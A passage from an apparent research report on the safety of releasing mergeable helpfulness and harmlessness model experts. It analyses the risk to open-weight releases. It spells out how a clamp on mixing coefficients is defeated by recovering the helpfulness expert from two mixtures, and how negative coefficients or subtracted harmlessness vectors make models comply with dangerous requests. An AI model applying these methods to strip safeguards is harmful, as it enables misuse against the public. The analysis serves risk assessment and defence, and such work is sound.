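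Even if the designer keeps the experts on a server and lets users download the mixtures they choose, the clamp protects the helpfulness expert only until someone has two different mixtures. Each mixture is a point on the line through the two experts, so two different ones determine the whole line. One user can download both, or two users can compare their files. If the permitted range includes λ = 0, one of those downloads can be the harmlessness expert.

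Training new experts before each release would put the new mixture on a different line, but perhaps not a very different one. Liang and colleagues trained their experts with three random seeds and compared the directions of the parameter changes. With DPO, the cosine similarity between runs was 0.998 for both the helpfulness and the harmlessness expert, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Two changes of equal length would therefore differ by about 6 percent of that length. With reinforcement learning, the similarity was lower, at 0.925 for helpfulness and 0.896 for harmlessness. A designer who retrains with DPO on the same data may therefore publish a second mixture close to the first line, though the recovery formula would also magnify the mismatch.

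### More than two experts

A scheme with N experts works the same way. Write the coefficients of each released mixture as one row of a table C. The mixtures are then C times the experts, and if C has N rows and none of them is a combination of the others, the recipient can invert it:

mixtures = C · experts, so experts = C⁻¹ · mixtures.

A recipient with N independent mixtures and their coefficients can therefore recover all N experts. Recovering only the helpfulness expert may take fewer. Suppose a scheme has experts for helpfulness, humour and harmlessness, and the clamp requires harmlessness to make up at least half of every mixture. One permitted mixture is half helpfulness and half harmlessness, and another is the harmlessness expert alone. Twice the first minus the second is the helpfulness expert, so the recipient needs only these two mixtures, neither of which contains humour.

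Researchers already use this kind of inversion for ordinary purposes. In *Bone Soups*, the designer trains each model on a blend of rewards, then inverts the table of blends to find the coefficients that match a user's preference. The method requires this table to be invertible. If one model is trained on a 60–40 blend of two objectives and the other on a 40–60 blend, a user who wants only the first objective gets the coefficients 3 and −2. The result only approximates a model trained on the first objective alone, because the designer blended the rewards before training. When the designer instead merges the parameters after training, inversion recovers the original models exactly, up to rounding.

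### What makes the recovery inexact

The released files store rounded numbers, and the recovery formula magnifies the rounding errors. If every parameter in the two mixtures is off by at most ε, each parameter in the recovered helpfulness expert is off by at most (2−a−b)/(a−b) times ε. For a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, the error grows 6 times in the worst case, when the errors in the two mixtures have opposite signs. If those errors are independent and similar in size, the typical error grows about 4.3 times.

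| Released mixtures | Helpfulness expert | Largest error growth |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 and λ = 0 | 2·θ(0.5) − 1·θ(0) | 3 times |
| λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.3 | 3.5·θ(0.5) − 2.5·θ(0.3) | 6 times |
| λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4 | 6·θ(0.5) − 5·θ(0.4) | 11 times |
| λ = 0.1 and λ = 0 | 10·θ(0.1) − 9·θ(0) | 19 times |
| λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.49 | 51·θ(0.5) − 50·θ(0.49) | 101 times |

In the toy example, rounding both mixtures to whole numbers leaves the balanced model at (2, 1), changes the cautious one to (1, 1), and makes the recovered expert (4.5, 1) instead of (4, 0). This rounding is very coarse, but the quality of the recovery depends on the size of the rounding error relative to the distance between the experts, which can be small for fine-tuned copies of one model. A designer who publishes only heavily compressed mixtures with nearly equal coefficients could therefore make the recovery quite poor. But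 rounding that hides the difference between the experts also hides the difference between the mixtures, so users would get little from choosing between them. Someone who wants harmful answers also doesn't need an exact copy of the expert, only a working model that refuses less.

Unknown coefficients are a more serious obstacle, but users who set λ themselves already know it. If the designer publishes two mixtures without their coefficients, the recipient still has the line and lacks only the distance to move along it. They can try several distances and test each result. The search is harder if the coefficients vary by layer. *Expert Merging* (2025) learns a separate coefficient for each expert in each layer, so a model with 32 layers and two experts has 64 of them. The recipient would then have to guess a distance along a separate line in each layer.

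Merging along a curve also breaks the formulas above. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) combines three experts by spherical interpolation, which follows an arc instead of a straight line. It merges two with coefficients that vary by layer and then adds the third. For the toy experts, which are at right angles to each other, the halfway point on the arc is about (2.83, 1.41) instead of (2, 1). A recipient who has the harmlessness expert and uses the straight-line formula gets (5.66, 0.83) instead of the correct (4, 0). But the midpoint is still a sum of the two experts, each multiplied by about 0.707, so a recipient who knows this can still recover (4, 0). A curve therefore protects the other expert only if the recipient doesn't know the merging rule or its settings.

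Steps that lose information protect better than a limit on the coefficients. If the merging rule sets small parameter changes to zero, no formula can restore them. Further training after the merge also moves the mixture off the line by an amount the recipient doesn't know. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* tried a short round of such training to repair formatting, and its effect on recovery would depend on how far it moved the parameters. These steps might prevent someone from recovering the helpfulness expert by algebra in a particular release, but they were designed to improve the model, so anyone using them for protection would have to test how much of the expert could still be recovered.

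### Bounds on outputs, coefficients and ingredients

Rame and colleagues took the phrase "personalization within bounds" from *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023), where the bounds apply to what a model may output. Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of rules. The company that provides the model must block responses that are very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content. That company, or one that builds an application on the model, can add its own restrictions. Users can then personalize the model within those limits. A lower tier cannot override a higher one, so if the provider forbids advice on making bombs, no user can personalize the model to give it.

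This arrangement depends on someone standing between the user and the model. Kirk and colleagues describe models as "only files and code" until a company embeds them in an application, and they expect users to deal with a model directly only in rare cases. They also say that enforcement will always be imperfect, and that anyone with enough skill and computing power can use open-sourced models to host their own personalised system. When users merge the experts themselves, direct access becomes normal. The user is then also the model provider, so there is no one else to enforce the top tier.

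A limit on the mixing coefficients restricts how much of each expert goes into a mixture, whereas Rame and colleagues' carefully inspected rewards would restrict which experts exist. A restriction on the experts is much stronger after a release because it is in the parameters, so every copy of the files includes it. For example, a user gains little by running the helpfulness expert alone if that expert refuses dangerous requests.

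Whether inspection prevents misuse then depends on what the inspector looks for. Rame and colleagues suggested inspection because they worried that personalized models would reinforce users' biases and polarize public debate, and they did not work out a test for misuse. An inspector could reasonably approve a helpfulness reward because it measures helpfulness accurately, even if, like Tanwar and Atanasova's, it favours answers to dangerous questions. To prevent misuse, the inspector has to ask whether a model trained on this reward alone would be safe to give to a stranger. A pure helpfulness reward may well fail that test, and the designer would then have to build some harmlessness into it, which amounts to a safety floor.

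Inspecting the reward is also no substitute for inspecting the expert. Rame and colleagues warn that training can exploit flaws in a reward and that a model can generalize badly beyond its training data.

Safe experts don't guarantee that every model a user merges from them is safe. A bound on the experts is most convincing for ordinary mixtures, with coefficients between 0 and 1, but users can also subtract an expert by giving it a negative coefficient. Rame and colleagues mention that negative coefficients can force a model to lose some behaviours, and they present this as a way to fix problems. A user could also give the harmlessness expert a negative coefficient.

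The risk is easiest to see in Liang and colleagues' method. They train one model to prefer the more harmless answer in each pair and another, with the labels swapped, to prefer the more harmful one. The difference between the two models' parameters is a "preference vector", which users can add to a starting model in any amount. Adding the harmlessness vector is supposed to make the model safer, and subtracting it is supposed to make the model less safe. Liang and colleagues tested amounts from −1 to 1 and describe negative amounts as especially useful for neutral preferences such as verbosity. A designer who published only the harmlessness vector, believing it to be safe, would also be giving users a way to remove harmlessness by subtracting the vector.

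### Careless and determined users

Liang and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases preference vectors provide usage guidelines and validate the vectors' safety, but how much this helps depends on who receives the files.

A careless user might drag a slider all the way to "helpful" because it sounds like the best setting, or build a homework assistant on the helpfulness expert because its file name looks promising. Guidelines can prevent both mistakes, and so can a limit in the official merging program, which works even if the user reads nothing. The limit works less well when people merge the experts with other software, because it is built into the program and not the files. A company's developers may download the files and never learn that a limit existed. The designer can reduce this risk by stating the limit in the documentation that accompanies each file and by labelling the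 helpfulness expert as unsuitable for use on its own.

A determined user reads the same guidelines and learns which settings the designer considers dangerous. If the helpfulness expert is among the files, the user can bypass the clamp and ignore the documentation without any effort. If the designer released two mixtures instead, the user has to do some algebra to recover the expert, which is a small obstacle for anyone able to run an open-weight model. Releasing a single mixture blocks this route, but the user could still remove the mixture's refusals with further training.

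Safety validation can also help against determined users, but only if it happens before the release and its results can block the release. Liang and colleagues use an amount of 1 for each vector by default because their validation scores peaked around there. Testing a release at that setting would show how it behaves for people who keep the defaults. To learn what a determined user could do, the designer has to test each expert by itself, recover any expert that can be worked out from the published mixtures, and try amounts outside the recommended range, including negative ones. If one of these models readily helps with dangerous requests, the designer has to change what goes into the release, because rewording the guidelines won't fix the problem.

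## What do experiments show about safety as the mixing changes?

In most experiments, safety falls as the helpfulness expert's share of the mixture grows, and it falls further if a user gives harmlessness a negative coefficient. The size of the fall differs greatly between studies, probably in part because their starting models differ. The studies also use different prompts and scoring systems, so their scores can't be compared directly.

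### From one expert to the other

Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest recent figures for merged parameters in their paper *Swiss-Knife*. They compared their own steering method with several others, including Rewarded Soups. They used a version of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B with three DPO-trained adapters, one each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. For Rewarded Soups, they tested seven mixes: each adapter alone, each pair in equal shares, and all three in equal shares.

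Every mixture answered the same 120 prompts. Forty came from Anthropic's helpfulness data, forty from its harmlessness data, and forty from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. A larger Qwen model rated the answers. The safety score is 1 minus the average of the toxicity and harmfulness ratings, so 1 is the best possible score. The balanced score is the harmonic mean of safety, quality and honesty, which drops sharply if any of the three is low.

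| Helpfulness / honesty / harmlessness | Safety | Quality | Honesty | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.910 | 0.714 | 0.538 | 0.688 |
| ½ / ½ / 0 | 0.937 | 0.716 | 0.576 | 0.714 |
| 0 / 1 / 0 | 0.940 | 0.700 | 0.598 | 0.720 |
| ⅓ / ⅓ / ⅓ | 0.974 | 0.709 | 0.669 | 0.763 |
| ½ / 0 / ½ | 0.993 | 0.675 | 0.686 | 0.760 |
| 0 / ½ / ½ | 0.996 | 0.628 | 0.665 | 0.732 |
| 0 / 0 / 1 | 0.998 | 0.408 | 0.483 | 0.543 |

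The helpfulness expert alone had a safety score of 0.910, the lowest of any method at any setting in the study. When Karmakar and colleagues ran the starting model seven times without steering it, its safety score stayed between 0.968 and 0.981, so chance variation of that size can't explain the helpfulness expert's low score.

An equal mix of the helpfulness and harmlessness experts scored 0.993 on safety, higher than the 0.954 that a straight line between the two experts' scores would give. An ordinary user who merges them equally therefore gets nearly all the available safety. But a designer who tests only this mix would see an excellent safety score and learn nothing about the helpfulness expert in the same download. The researchers tested no other blends of these two experts, so the point at which safety starts to drop is unknown.

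At the other end, the harmlessness expert was very safe but not very useful, with a quality score that fell to 0.408. Karmakar and colleagues call this setting the "refuse-everything corner". Users who start there have good reason to move towards helpfulness. Averaging over all seven settings hides both extremes. Rewarded Soups averaged 0.964 for safety, the same as the researchers' own method, whose scores ranged only from 0.955 to 0.973.

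Tsoi and Dönmez measured a much steeper loss of safety. They started from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model from 2023, and used PKU-SafeRLHF data to train separate models for different balances of helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested these on 700 held-out examples from the same dataset and scored the answers with a cost model from the Safe RLHF project. Cost models of this kind are trained to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below zero. The average cost was −2.37 for the model trained only on harmlessness and 13.20 for the one trained only on helpfulness. When helpfulness made up a tenth of the training objective, the average was already 2.53.

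The same researchers then tested whether merging could replace training at a new balance. For each target balance, they averaged the adapters of the trained models on either side. The last column below is the simple average of those two models' costs.

| Helpfulness share | Cost when trained directly | Cost when merged | Average cost of the two parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.53 | −0.29 | −0.14 |
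| 0.3 | 5.54 | 4.37 | 3.96 |
| 0.5 | 7.94 | 8.09 | 7.84 |
| 0.7 | 10.58 | 10.86 | 10.81 |
| 0.9 | 11.97 | 12.42 | 12.48 |

The merged models were less harmful than the directly trained ones at the two lowest shares and slightly more harmful at the other three. Leaving out the middle target, the typical gap in cost between merged and directly trained models was 1.18, about half the gap from using the nearest trained model instead of merging. The gap in helpfulness scores was about the same whether merging or using the nearest trained model. Across both scores and all five targets, half of the ten comparisons between merging and direct training showed no detectable difference, though Tsoi and Dönmez do not treat this as proof of equivalence. They trained each model only once, so some of the gaps may be noise. For example, the directly trained model at 0.1 was more harmful than the one at 0.2.

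Each merged model's cost was close to the average of its parents' costs. The linear mode connectivity hypothesis behind Rewarded Soups requires a merged model to be at least as harmless as that average, and three of the five fell slightly short. These results suggest that designers shouldn't count on merging to add safety. The experiment also merged close neighbours, most of which had been trained on both objectives, so it can't show how a merge of the two pure experts would behave.

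### What a safe starting model can hide

A helpfulness expert scored 0.910 for safety, but this average dilutes any harm because only 40 of the 120 test prompts came from the harmlessness data. If all the lost safety was on those 40 prompts, the expert averaged 0.73 on them. By the same calculation, the starting model averaged about 0.93.

The starting model also behaved safely before any steering, with an average safety score of 0.975 and refusals on about 30 percent of all prompts. Karmakar and colleagues describe it only as a supervised fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, so its history of safety training is unclear. The helpfulness expert began with this model's refusals, and the work on helpful-only models suggests that ordinary helpfulness training can leave many refusals in place. The 0.910 score may therefore reflect the starting model more than the helpfulness objective.

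Experts built on less cautious starting models look worse. Shi and colleagues also started from Alpaca-7B, and their helpfulness expert scored −8.26 for harmlessness on a reward model's scale. Liang and colleagues first trained open-weight models on a general instruction-following dataset. They print four models' answers to a question about how to traffic people by force or deception. The harmlessness expert called it unacceptable, while the helpfulness expert began explaining what the user would need. One example can't show how often this happens, but it is the behaviour a designer should worry about.

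The starting model may not be the whole explanation. Shi, Liang, Tsoi and their co-authors all trained on data from the BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF family, where annotators can mark a dangerous answer as the more helpful one. That data could itself teach a model to comply with dangerous requests. Training the same helpfulness expert twice on the same data, once from a safety-trained model and once from a raw pre-trained one, would help separate the two causes. Until someone does this, a good result on a safety-trained starting model shouldn't reassure a designer who plans to use the recipe on another model.

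The way a designer runs an expert can also hide its behaviour. In Karmakar and colleagues' own method, a small instruction-tuned model proposes seven possible next steps, and the adapters only help to choose one. With the mix set entirely to helpfulness, this method had a safety score of 0.955. The helpfulness expert can't pick a harmful step if none of the seven is harmful. A person who downloads the adapter can have it write the answers itself, so the lower score of 0.910 is the relevant one for a release.

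### Beyond the helpfulness expert

The helpfulness expert isn't the least safe model a user can make. Shi and colleagues' multi-objective decoding, which combines the experts' predictions instead of merging their parameters, shows why. Suppose that a model can give only two answers to a dangerous request, a compliant one and a refusal. Then

odds of complying = (helpfulness expert's odds)^w₁ × (harmlessness expert's odds)^w₂, with w₁ + w₂ = 1.

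If the helpfulness expert complies half the time, its odds of complying are 1. If the harmlessness expert complies once in a hundred times, its odds are 1/99. With coefficients of 0.5 each, the combination complies about 9 percent of the time. With coefficients of 2 and −1, the odds become 1² × 99, so it complies 99 percent of the time. A negative coefficient pushes more strongly towards compliance when the harmlessness expert refuses more reliably.

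Shi and colleagues tested this on the two experts they had trained from Alpaca-7B, one on the "better" labels in BeaverTails and one on the "safer" labels. Reward models scored the answers, and higher scores are better.

| Helpfulness coefficient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness coefficient | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| Harmlessness score | −8.26 | −11.96 | −13.47 | −13.78 | −14.88 |
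| Helpfulness score | 7.28 | 7.45 | 8.59 | 8.68 | 7.49 |

More than half of the total drop in harmlessness occurred in the first step past the helpfulness expert. The helpfulness score held up throughout, so the model still gave usable answers. The researchers concluded that nobody needs to train an unsafe model, because harmlessness training already provides what a user needs to make a model less safe. By that reasoning, releasing the harmlessness expert also carries risk.

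Positive coefficients can have an equally large effect in the other direction. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models, one of them tuned for safety. On Toxigen, a test for toxic statements about groups of people, the coding model alone scored 5, where lower is better. A combination that gave the coding model a coefficient of 0.75 and the safety model only 0.1 scored 0.58, and it also did better on the coding test. Toxigen doesn't measure willingness to help with crimes, though, and a small safety coefficient may reduce that less.

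Karmakar and colleagues also tested multi-objective decoding, with very different results. It refused two-thirds of all prompts and had an average safety score of 0.991. But with all the weight on helpfulness, both multi-objective decoding and Rewarded Soups should reduce to the helpfulness expert running alone, and the researchers report the same sampling settings for both, so their scores should be nearly equal. Instead, multi-objective decoding scored 0.992 for safety and 0.363 for quality, while Rewarded Soups scored 0.910 and 0.714. The most likely cause seems to be a difference in implementation, so this comparison is weak evidence that combining outputs is safer than merging parameters.

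Merging parameters works less well with negative coefficients than multi-objective decoding does. When Shi and colleagues merged their experts' parameters with coefficients of 5 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness, the merged model answered a question about arson by repeating a single word. Multi-objective decoding gave a cheerful, harmful answer at the same setting. But these coefficients are extreme, since they place the merged model beyond the helpfulness expert by four times the distance between the two experts. A user who wants harmful answers can choose a smaller step.

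Liang and colleagues' preference vectors show that smaller steps can work. A harmlessness vector is the difference between a harmless model and a deliberately harmful one, which they trained on the same answer pairs with the labels swapped:

v_harmless = θ_harmless − θ_harmful.

They make a helpfulness vector in the same way, from a helpful and an unhelpful model. A user adds chosen amounts a and b of the two vectors to the starting model θ₀:

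θ = θ₀ + a·v_helpful + b·v_harmless.

The researchers tested this on held-out prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They scored the answers with reward and cost models trained on the rest of that dataset, and reversed the sign of the cost so that a higher score means a more harmless answer. On Llama-3.2-3B, adding both vectors, each with a coefficient of 1, raised harmlessness from −2.27 to 3.59 and helpfulness from 0.25 to 1.39. The harmlessness vector doesn't account for all of that gain, because the two vectors point partly in the same direction (cosine similarity 0.38).

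The harmful model contributed a good deal to the result. When the researchers added only what the helpful and harmless models had learned, harmlessness reached just 1.97. Some of the difference may arise because adding the full vector moves the model further. The changes learned by the harmless and harmful models point in roughly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.61, so if they are equally large, the full vector is about 1.8 times as long as either one.

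The researchers merged parameters in Llama-3.1-8B by simple addition and subtraction. They tried amounts of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 for each vector, for a total of 25 combinations. They report that the helpfulness and harmlessness scores moved smoothly in the intended directions and that negative amounts, down to −1, reversed the effects.

The consequence for a release follows from the formula. With a = 0 and b = −1, the user gets

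θ = θ₀ + θ_harmful − θ_harmless.

This model contains everything the harmful model learned and moves away from everything the harmless model learned. It could be less safe than the deliberately harmful model itself, although Liang and colleagues don't compare the two. A designer might train the harmful model only to make a file labelled "harmlessness", then delete the model and publish the file, but anyone who subtracts that file puts the harmful training back.

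### Unsafe merges by accident

Users can lose safety without meaning to. In the Rewarded Soups sweep, the starting model had a safety score of 0.975, while the honesty expert alone scored 0.940 and the even blend of honesty and helpfulness scored 0.937. A user could choose either setting because they wanted an honest assistant, with no interest in harmful answers, and give no weight to harmlessness.

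Harmlessness can also fall when the amount of the harmlessness vector stays fixed. Liang and colleagues added two more vectors to their Llama-3.2-3B model, one for honesty and one for psychologically supportive answers. With only the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors, the harmlessness score was 3.59. Adding the honesty vector reduced it to 3.37, adding the supportive one reduced it to 2.91, and adding both reduced it to 2.67. All of these scores are still far better than the starting model's −2.27. But a merging program that checked only the amount of the harmlessness vector would have missed the decline, because that amount hadn't been reduced.

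The likely cause is interference, where vectors change the same parts of the model in conflicting ways. Measured interference rose from 0.41 with two vectors to 2.33 with four. The losses can build up as a user adds more styles and skills, even though each addition may seem harmless by itself.

People also merge models that weren't designed to be combined, such as a medical model and a coding model from different developers. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, tested several common merging methods and found that they pass on misalignment along with expertise. One unsafe model can therefore make the merged model unsafe, even when the person merging them only wanted to make it more capable. That person may not know which model is unsafe, especially if its documentation reports only scores on medicine or code.

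Merging can also make a model safer. Thakkar, More and colleagues (2025) developed MergeAlign, which merges a specialist model with a safety-aligned one, and found that it could restore safety the specialist had lost. A merge takes on some of the behaviour of each parent, so adding an unsafe parent tends to make a safe model less safe, and adding a safe parent tends to make an unsafe model safer. Tsoi and Dönmez's merges followed this pattern, each scoring between its two parents. It is therefore hard to judge a merged model's safety without knowing which models went into it.

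Even knowing how the parent models behave does not guarantee how their merge will behave. Shi and colleagues note that two networks can behave identically with different parameters. In an attention layer, which determines how much each word draws on the others, the output depends on a product of two matrices, and flipping the sign of both leaves that product unchanged. With single numbers in place of matrices, 2 × 3 and (−2) × (−3) both equal 6, but averaging the numbers first gives 0 × 0 = 0. Two equally safe parents could therefore, in principle, produce a merge that keeps neither parent's refusals, though experts fine-tuned briefly from one starting model are unlikely to differ this drastically. The same researchers also prove that, under the usual training penalty, the best model for a given balance is not guaranteed in general to be among the merges, so designers have to rely on tests.

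### Why tests miss unsafe mixtures

Mixing coefficients can take any value, so a designer can test only a sample of mixtures. Two experts mixed in steps of 0.1 give a manageable 11 mixtures, but six experts give 3,003, and running 700 prompts on each would produce about 2.1 million answers. These counts assume that the coefficients are non-negative and sum to one. If each vector can instead be added in any of five amounts, as in Liang and colleagues' grid, six vectors give 15,625 combinations. The designer also cannot list in advance the experts that users will add from elsewhere.

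A designer can save effort by testing the extremes first, since the least safe models in these studies were mostly at or beyond the helpfulness end. Starting there doesn't require assuming anything about how the mixtures in between behave. But these tests will miss interference that appears only when a user combines several vectors.

Average scores can also hide how harm is distributed across answers. A harm score of 0.09 could mean that every answer is slightly rude, or that nine answers in a hundred are fully harmful and the rest are fine. A designer deciding whether to publish an expert needs to know which is true. An average over many topics can hide a complete failure on one. If a mixture answers every question about poisons but such questions make up 1 percent of the test, the average will barely move.

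The choice of judge can even reverse the ranking. Liang and colleagues scored the same Llama-3.1-8B models in three ways. On the cost model's scale, reversed so that higher is safer, an evenly weighted Rewarded Soup got 5.57 for harmlessness and a rival method called BFPO got −1.59. GPT-4o also rated the soup as safer, at 8.6 out of 10 against 5.9. But Perspective API, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that detects toxic language, rated the soup's answers as more harmful, at 0.066 against 0.051. The rankings may differ because polite instructions for a crime contain little toxic language, so a designer who relied on Perspective alone could pick the wrong model.

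A high harmlessness score may also come from refusing nearly everything. When Liang and colleagues built their vectors with reinforcement learning instead of DPO, the harmlessness score on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 3.25 to 5.93, but the refusal score on ordinary factual questions also rose, from 0.10 to 0.70. Users are likely to turn harmlessness down in such a model, so its score at the default setting is a poor guide to how harmless it will be in use.

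The settings for generating text also affect scores. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with other objectives, Tsoi and Dönmez found that discouraging repetition raised the average scores on both objectives by more than 0.1, when most models scored between 0.4 and 0.6. They couldn't tell how much of the increase came from better answers and how much from the reward model giving repetitive text lower scores. Someone who downloads a model also chooses these settings, and may not choose the ones the designer tested.

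Small prompt sets can miss rare failures. If a mixture gives no harmful answers to forty representative prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 7 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. With 900 prompts, that upper limit falls to about 0.3 percent. Even a low rate offers little protection against a patient user, who can keep asking the same question. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a hundred tries, and the tries are independent, a user who asks a hundred times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one.

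## How much risk does shipping the experts add to an open release?

Any open-weight release carries some risk of misuse, so the fair comparison is with what the designer could have published instead, namely an ordinary aligned assistant built from the same starting model. Harm that a recipient could have caused with the assistant anyway doesn't count against the experts. One way to express the rest is a sum over groups of people who might do harm:

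added risk = Σ N · (q − p) · h.

In each group of N people, a share p would end up with a compliant version of the model after the ordinary release, and a share q would after the release of the experts. The term h is the extra harm expected from each person who has the compliant version, compared with the harm they would do using other models, search engines and books.

Suppose 95 of 100 skilled attackers would get a compliant version from the ordinary release, and all 100 would get one from the experts, an increase of 5 people. Suppose also that among 10,000 unskilled people with a passing wish to do harm, the experts raise the share with a compliant version from 5 to 50 percent, an increase of 4,500 people. Most of the added risk then comes from the unskilled group, unless a skilled attacker does at least 900 times as much harm as an unskilled one. These numbers are invented, but the change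 will usually be smaller for skilled attackers because they can manage without the designer's help.

### Why the experts might add little

Recipients can cheaply train the refusals out of an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even when a model resists thousands of steps of such training, the attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Most people who want a model without safeguards don't have to train it themselves, since thousands of text models with their safeguards trained away are already public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a single modified copy can reach a large number of users. In the example, if somebody publishes a copy of the ordinary assistant with its refusals removed and this raises the unskilled group's share to 40 percent,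 the experts add 1,000 people instead of 4,500.

A copy stripped of its refusals may also be more useful for misuse than a helpfulness expert, because an expert trained on ordinary preferences can still refuse many of the requests its starting model refused.

Many developers also publish the raw pre-trained model alongside the finished assistant. The raw model has no refusal training to remove, and public preference datasets such as BeaverTails contain helpfulness labels. Someone with modest skill can therefore train a rough equivalent of the helpfulness expert from public material.

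In some fields, the ordinary release rarely refuses. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers tests of two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks. Safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but complied after the testers repeated the request a few times. The models might refuse more often if a user openly described a crime, but for technical security work p is already close to 1, so an expert can add little risk.

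Someone looking for harmful help can also use another designer's model. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI capabilities, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the merging experiments used small models that are far behind the best open ones, so an attacker would have little reason to choose a helpfulness expert made from one of them.

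Estimates for hacking ability vary more. AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable at cyber tasks as a closed model from February. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3. These organizations use different tests, so the figures don't show whether the gap has widened again. It may have widened, because AISI saw unusually large jumps in two closed models in April 2026 and cautioned that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat them.

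### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI considered the marginal risk of an open release in detail before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal rates describe only the model as released, and that a determined attacker will modify it. So they trained a version of their own model that almost never refused but kept its general abilities, and then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

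OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, in deciding whether to release the model, the company asked whether an attacker could raise it to OpenAI's "High" level of capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the company's strongest fine-tuning had not reached that level. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It found that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most tests. Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk to be small.

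A designer who runs this kind of test already assumes that attackers will get a version without refusals. If the model passes, the helpfulness expert gives a well-funded attacker no capability that the test didn't cover, provided the designer trained the tested version at least as hard as the expert. But the test measures what the most capable attacker could achieve, not how many other people would get that far. OpenAI kept its refusal-free versions private even though it judged the model safe enough to release.

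The biology scores in the study rose mainly because the researchers had removed the model's refusals and trained it to browse the web. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. It had never refused on the hacking tests, so removing refusals brought no benefit there. This suggests that a helpfulness expert adds risk to an ordinary release only where the ordinary model would have refused.

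Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in comparing each release with what is already public. If ten developers, one after another, release a model that scores two points above the best open one, each can truthfully call the added risk small, but together they raise the best open score by twenty points. Developers of helpfulness experts could make the same excuse by citing the uncensored models already online. A designer therefore needs to consider the absolute risk as well.

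Few designers have the evidence to do this. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most-downloaded language model families released in 2025 and found that only the gpt-oss documentation described tests of a tampered version. The designer of a merging scheme has less excuse for not testing, since the helpfulness expert is already trained.

### Why the experts might add something

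All the arguments for a small effect assume that somebody removes the safeguards or looks for a model that already has them removed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, though highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. The lack of incentive may matter more than the lack of skill. Someone who is furious with a neighbour for one evening is unlikely to start a training project, but might move a slider to "helpful" and ask again. With the experts on their machine, they don't need data, training hardware or knowledge of how refusals work.

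The difference should be greatest for models that many people can run but few can retrain. The largest open-weight models require so much equipment and expertise that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Those actors could probably strip the safeguards themselves. A small model with two adapters, by contrast, runs on a home computer. Small models are also improving quickly. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards caught up with the best available performance within a year or less.

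The helpfulness expert's quality is a weaker reason for concern. Crude removal of refusals can damage a model, and even Jinx lost some of its original ability. The expert shouldn't have that kind of damage, because its designer trained it to perform well. However, OpenAI's researchers removed refusals with little loss of ability, so the expert's advantage is only over amateur work and may not last as those methods spread.

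The designer's reputation probably matters more. A company that bans its staff from installing anonymous "uncensored" models may approve a download from a respected laboratory. Model-hosting platforms already struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules, and they would have little reason to suspect a component of an official personalization tool.

After an ordinary release, only people who seek out a compliant version get one, but the merging scheme puts the helpfulness expert in every download. Some people will deploy it by mistake, perhaps in an application for children or for people in distress. The example with 10,000 people who wished to do harm doesn't include them. Each mistake may do far less damage than a deliberate attack, but there could be many more of them.

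The designer can't recall the experts after releasing them, because open-weight models "come with no undo button" (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testing found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote their review. An ordinary open-weight assistant can't be recalled either, so permanence alone is no reason to prefer one. But permanence does make a mistake about the helpfulness expert more serious, because the designer can't respond to early reports of misuse by removing that file and leaving the rest.

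Merging also makes the expert harder to trace. Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's parameters which earlier model it came from, but Casper and colleagues found that these methods mostly assume a single parent and don't yet handle models made by averaging several. If a user merges the helpfulness expert into another model and publishes the result, the designer may never find out.

### What a compliant model is worth to an unskilled person

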